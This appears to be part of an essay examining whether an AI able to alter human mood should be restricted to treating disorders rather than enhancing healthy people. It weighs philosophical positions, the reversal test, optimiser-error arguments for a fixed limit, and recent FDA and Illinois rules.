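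Knowing whether a mood system has failed does help an AI judge the risk of removing a low mood. When the system is working, low mood often has a cause that the person ought to deal with, such as a bad marriage, and an AI that removed the feeling could leave the cause in place. This danger is smaller if the system has failed. That is a sound but indirect reason for an AI to care about disorder, and it doesn't cover the false alarms that a working system produces, which Nesse thinks are often safe to block.

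### Well-being as the only reason

The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Guy Kahane would reject premise 2. Their view, called welfarism, is that treating an illness and enhancing a healthy person have the same purpose, which is to make the person's life go better. Savulescu therefore calls treatments "a subclass of enhancements". If Ben would gain from being less gloomy, an AI has a reason to help him, and if he would gain more than Anna, it has a stronger reason to help him than to help her.

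In *Limits to human enhancement*, Hofmann (2017) replies that well-being is at least as contested as health, and that writers on enhancement tend to confuse "better" with "more". People can usually say what is bad about despair, but they find it much harder to say how cheerful a person ought to be.

Rueda and colleagues raise a different problem for welfarists who measure well-being by whether people get what they prefer. People in terrible circumstances often adapt by wanting very little, and an AI could produce the same adaptation deliberately. They propose instead that medicine, including enhancement, should expand people's freedom to pursue lives they have reason to value. By this standard, an AI would be allowed to help Ben if gloom kept him from things he cared about, but not to leave anyone on a "bliss loop", because a person in that state can do hardly anything. But this standard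 doesn't limit how far an AI could raise someone's energy and confidence either, since more of both nearly always opens up more options.

Prevention is another difficulty for premise 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that vaccines are a standard part of medicine even though they strengthen the defences of people who aren't ill, sometimes beyond the normal range. An AI might offer to protect people against depression. If it did so by raising everyone's mood, about four-fifths of them would get the enhancement without any episode to prevent, going by Gilman and colleagues' figures. A vaccine is a better model, since it makes no noticeable difference until an infection arrives. The rule could allow preventive measures that leave mood alone until an episode begins.

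I think Savulescu and Kahane are right that healthy people can have good reasons to want a better mood.

That doesn't require anyone to reject the rule, because well-being could be the only thing that matters here and still be a dangerous goal to give a powerful optimiser.

### The healer's role

Some defenders of the line appeal to the purpose of medicine. The bioethicist Daniel Callahan limits medicine to preventing disease, relieving the suffering it causes, caring for the ill, and helping people avoid an early or painful death. Edmund Pellegrino, a physician and philosopher, likewise wrote of the doctor's "time-honored role as healer". If an AI that acts on mood takes over this role, it should presumably accept the same limits.

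Boorse (2016), in *Goals of Medicine*, argues that the medical tradition never had these limits. Defenders of the line borrow his account of disease more often than any other, so he is an awkward opponent for them. Hippocratic writings include a recipe under the heading "Contraceptive", although fertility is not a disease. Even if the tradition is dated from the rise of modern medicine in the nineteenth century, it included pain relief in childbirth almost from the start, and labour pain is normal for the species.

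Victorian critics of anaesthesia in childbirth made this point, calling labour pain "physiological", and some doctors thought pain was useful. The obstetrician James Young Simpson defended the practice against religious critics by noting that God had put Adam to sleep before removing his rib. Queen Victoria took chloroform, and the critics lost the argument. Boorse also mentions the long-sightedness of middle age, which can't be a disease by his definition because it is normal for the age group, yet nobody objects to reading glasses. He concludes that doctors may use their knowledge for a patient's benefit whether or not doing so promotes health, and that this removes a common objection to enhancement.

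Boorse's history is convincing evidence that medicine treats more than disease, but it is a weaker precedent for raising mood. Pain relief in childbirth ends after some hours and can do no more than remove the pain, whereas an AI could always try for a little more happiness. The examples support letting an AI relieve normal suffering much better than letting it make contented people elated.

The argument from the doctor's role is also hard to apply to an AI. The bioethicist Erik Parens imagined "schmocters", who perform enhancements without claiming to practise medicine. A company could sell an AI on the same terms. Doing so would break no professional tradition, so anyone who wanted to stop it would have to argue that the enhancement itself was wrong or dangerous.

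### Respect for what is given

In its report *Beyond Therapy* (2003), the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, thought the distinction between therapy and enhancement was a useful place to start but could not settle the moral questions. It worried that mood-altering drugs would make people feel happy without the achievements and relationships that normally give them reason to be.

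Leon Kass, who chaired the Council, contrasted drugs with teaching and training, in which a learner can follow what the teacher says and does. In his view, someone who takes an enhancing drug can at best feel its effects "without understanding their meaning in human terms".

This is a serious objection to a pleasure electrode. But an antidepressant works the same way on Anna, who doesn't understand her recovery in human terms either. Kass could reply that the drug reconnects her feelings to her life, so she can enjoy a friend's visit again. That is a good reply, but it supports any intervention that leaves people responsive to events, including a modest one for Ben. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the objection that a person who chooses an enhancement after careful thought is hardly passive.

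The philosopher Michael Sandel, who sat on the Council, thinks enhancement expresses a wish to master human nature when we should appreciate much of it as a gift. He values "openness to the unbidden", a readiness to accept what we did not choose. He exempts medicine from this criticism because it aims at health and so is not "a boundless bid for mastery and dominion".

Having an AI maximise everyone's mood would be an attempt at mastery with almost no limit, so Sandel's worry applies to the case the rule is meant to prevent. It applies less well to Ben. Raising his mood from 31 to 45 has a definite end, and his gloom is no more of a gift than Anna's depression, which she didn't choose either. Sandel relies on the idea of natural human functions to say which unchosen traits people should accept, and this reopens the dispute over what counts as a disorder.

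Kahane and Savulescu answer objections like Sandel's by saying that if enhancement threatens our openness to the unbidden, we could enhance that openness. Hofmann replies that they would still have to show that the result was better. An AI raises a further problem, because people it had made more accepting would also be more likely to accept whatever it did to them next.

### Resnik and Gurcan

The bioethicist David Resnik argued in 2000 that an intervention isn't wrong merely because it has nothing to do with health. He held that treatments and enhancements should both be judged by why people want to use them, the likely consequences, and whether using them violates a moral standard. If he is right, premise 3 is false as stated, because an AI would have to examine each enhancement before rejecting it.

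Gurcan (2025), in *Moral Permissibility and Desert in the Therapy-Enhancement Distinction*, accepts this but thinks the distinction is still morally useful. Restoring health is valuable, but so are friendship, ambition and autonomy, and a state should normally let people pursue their own reasonable idea of a good life, which may include enhancement. But therapies are *generally* permissible, because existing laws and institutions can handle most of the problems they cause. Enhancements are only *conditionally* permissible. Before allowing one, we need to ask, for example, whether people would feel pressured to use it and whether those who refused would become second-class citizens. Society also owes people therapy, at least for now, but not enhancement.

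Gurcan admits that his distinction can't settle cases on its own. He thinks governments can use it to decide where to be vigilant and what to provide first. That is sensible when only a few people can have an AI-controlled implant, since Anna should get one before Ben. But it would only make Ben wait longer, whereas the treatment-only rule would never let him have one.

Gurcan's reasoning would also restrict treatment that the rule allows. On his account, therapies are generally permissible because institutions have grown up around doctors, hospitals and drugs. Few institutions yet supervise an AI that treats depression on its own, so by his standard such treatment would be conditionally permissible too, even for someone severely ill.

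Public opinion fits the rule better than Resnik's view does. Gurcan cites a Pew survey in which 72% of Americans thought gene editing was appropriate for treating serious diseases, while 80% thought using it to raise intelligence went too far. But he also describes experiments by Martin and colleagues in which people saw less of a moral difference between treatment and enhancement when everyone was sure of access. Some of the objection to enhancement may therefore be about fairness. An AI that made enhancement cheap would remove that part of the objection, and would probably also make enhancement seem normal.

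### The reversal test

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suspect that many objections to enhancement come from a bias towards the way things already are. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), they propose asking anyone who thinks it would be bad to raise some human trait whether it would be good to lower it. Someone who thinks both changes would be bad should explain why the present level is the best available. If they can't, we have some reason to suspect bias.

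Few people would want an AI to make everyone slightly gloomier. So someone who also opposes making everyone slightly happier has to explain why people's current average mood is about right. Evolution is a weak explanation, because it shaped mood for survival and reproduction in a world that has largely gone. People may need low moods to notice when things go wrong, but that explains only why mood should vary, not why its average should be where it is.

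Differences between people make the explanation even harder. The rule would leave Ben's mood at 31 and a healthy neighbour's at 65, and it would be a strange coincidence if each had the mood that was best for them.

Bostrom and Ord also describe a "double reversal" test, which works roughly like this for mood. Suppose a pollutant is about to lower everyone's mood by five points, and an AI can offset this only with a permanent treatment that raises it by five. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the pollutant disappears, so everyone will soon be five points happier than before the pollutant. If it would be wrong for the AI to undo its treatment then, it is hard to see why raising mood by five points would have been wrong without the pollutant.

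A critic might say that taking something away from people is worse than never giving it to them. That explains part of the reluctance to undo the treatment, but probably not all of it.

Hofmann thinks the charge of bias "turns the question on its head", because people who propose a change should show that it would be an improvement. He says that assuming change is good would be a "progress bias". He is right that the reversal test doesn't show that raising mood would be good, but it does show that the moral principle "leave it alone" needs a defence. Uncertainty about what would happen is an adequate defence for now, but it won't be if careful trials remove that uncertainty.

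### Pearce and the case against normal mood

The British philosopher David Pearce goes much further. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, first published online in 1995, he argues that biotechnology should abolish suffering and that ordinary human mood is far too low. Natural selection favoured traits that spread genes, and discontent often helped to spread them. He expects our descendants to see today's normal mood somewhat as we see chronic depression.

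Pearce wants people's moods to keep rising and falling with events, but within a range that lies wholly above what we now call neutral. This avoids Synofzik's objection to permanent rapture, since good news would still make people feel better.

If Pearce is right, returning people to normal is a poor target for treatment. He could keep the treatment-only rule and say that nearly everyone is ill. Boorse and Wakefield would not call normal mood a disorder, but a value-laden account with a high enough threshold for health would, and the rule would then restrict the AI very little.

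One reply is that most people don't find normal life so bad, and the survey by Bergsma and colleagues supports this. Pearce can answer that they have nothing better to compare it with. That may be true, but it makes his claim difficult to test before the change, and people whose moods an AI had raised would be biased judges.

It is harder to say what would happen to attachment. Suppose moods now mostly range between 30 and 70 on the 100-point scale, and Pearce's range is 80 to 100. A widow at her husband's funeral would then feel better than she would now feel on her wedding day. Pearce could say that she still misses her husband, still feels much worse than usual, and gains nothing from more pain. Many people would say that she is not grieving. A theory of disorder can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what love requires.

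### The line as a safeguard

A rule can be worth having even if the line it draws is morally arbitrary. Driving at 51 kilometres an hour is no more wrong in itself than driving at 49, but a speed limit of 50 still saves lives. Sport's medical exemption rules are similar, since few people think it is immoral for a healthy office worker to take a stimulant.

If the treatment-only rule states a moral truth, it should apply to doctors as much as to an AI, and better evidence should never relax it. If it is a safeguard, it can be stricter for an AI than for doctors, and people can loosen it later. People who defend it as a safeguard can also honestly tell Ben that he would benefit from treatment, and that they are refusing it because of what might happen if an AI could decide for itself whose mood to improve.

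The argument for such a safeguard can start from Malmqvist's observation that it is easier to specify what avoiding a disease involves than what improving a trait involves. Hofmann adds that bad states are generally easier to define than good ones.

People know how ordinary moods affect work, families and politics because billions have lived with them. A patient who returns to an ordinary mood therefore enters a familiar state, whereas nobody has seen a society in which an AI has raised everyone's mood.

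The second part concerns optimisation. Suppose an AI considers 100 ways of changing a healthy person's mood. None does any good overall, but the AI's estimate of each benefit contains a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the option that looks best will seem to be worth about 12.5 points, or about 19 if the AI considers 10,000 options. The AI could sincerely recommend that option, make an impressive case for it, and be wrong. If the AI may enhance mood whenever the expected benefit is large enough, a longer search makes this mistake more likely, whereas a fixed limit stops the AI however good its case looks.

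The same errors affect an AI's choice of treatment, but they do less damage there because Anna and her doctors know roughly what recovery looks like and can tell if she hasn't reached it.

The appeal to a known record is the weaker part. Naturally cheerful people are common and on the whole do well, so a mood of 65 has a record too. This suggests limiting the AI to the range of moods that people already have, which would allow it to help Ben. A defender can reply that someone an AI has raised to 65 may differ from someone who was always there, and that a country where everyone is at 65 would be new. Both points are reasonable, but they justify small trials at least as well as a ban.

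The point about optimisation is stronger, as long as the AI can't loosen the limit by broadening the concept of disorder. Moral arguments that disorder matters do little to prevent that.

### Lighter rules for wellness

Regulators already distinguish between illness and health, but they often set stricter requirements for products that claim to treat illness than for products that offer to improve healthy people.

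The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued in January, covers products for relaxation, self-esteem, mental acuity, sleep and sexual function. If such a product is low in risk and makes only wellness claims, the agency does not intend to check whether it meets the rules for medical devices. Its maker can therefore promise, with little scrutiny, to help people manage stress or to "enhance or improve sexual performance", but a promise to treat an anxiety disorder or erectile dysfunction would subject the product to the device rules.

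The lighter rules don't cover everything that acts on healthy people. An implant or a product that pierces the skin doesn't count as low-risk, and the guidance also excludes a neurostimulator for improving memory. The table compares the policy with the treatment-only rule.

| Product | FDA | Treatment-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| App that helps healthy people relax through music or advice | Light rules | Allowed |
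| App that treats an anxiety disorder | Device rules | Allowed |
| Implant that makes healthy people happier | Device rules | Forbidden |
| Implant that treats depression | Device rules | Allowed |

The FDA's approach makes sense for its purpose. A false promise to treat an illness can lead a sick person to give up care that works, while a useless relaxation app mostly wastes the user's time. The treatment-only rule addresses a different danger, that an AI will change healthy people very effectively.

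But the wellness policy depends heavily on what a company says its product is for. Two identical chatbots can face different rules because one advertisement mentions anxiety disorder and the other mentions stress. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the new guidance doesn't specifically address AI products, which leaves developers unsure when a chatbot qualifies. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a status page from an app maker, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 authorised AI-enabled devices in September and found no generative AI product for a mental-health condition among them.

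Illinois set a similar limit in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The act barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducted it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists could use AI for paperwork and other support, but could not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy. The act exempted religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that did not claim to be therapy.

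Under such a law, an AI may not treat a depressed woman by talking to her on its own, but it may be able to offer self-help to her contented sister. However, the act defines therapy to include services that "improve" mental health as well as those that diagnose and treat it, so a wellness chatbot that promised to improve its users' mental health could also fall under the ban.

The laws and the treatment-only rule could work together. An AI would need a diagnosis to justify directly altering someone's mood, and evidence of safety and benefit before doing so. But confusing the two would be dangerous. If engineers copied the wellness line into an AI's instructions, the AI would learn to be less careful with everyone else than with patients.

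The FDA (2026) is considering how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, and published a discussion paper in August. Patients, health-care providers and companies sent hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the paper's idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. An AI that adjusts an implant without supervision would score high on both, whether the implant was Anna's or Ben's.
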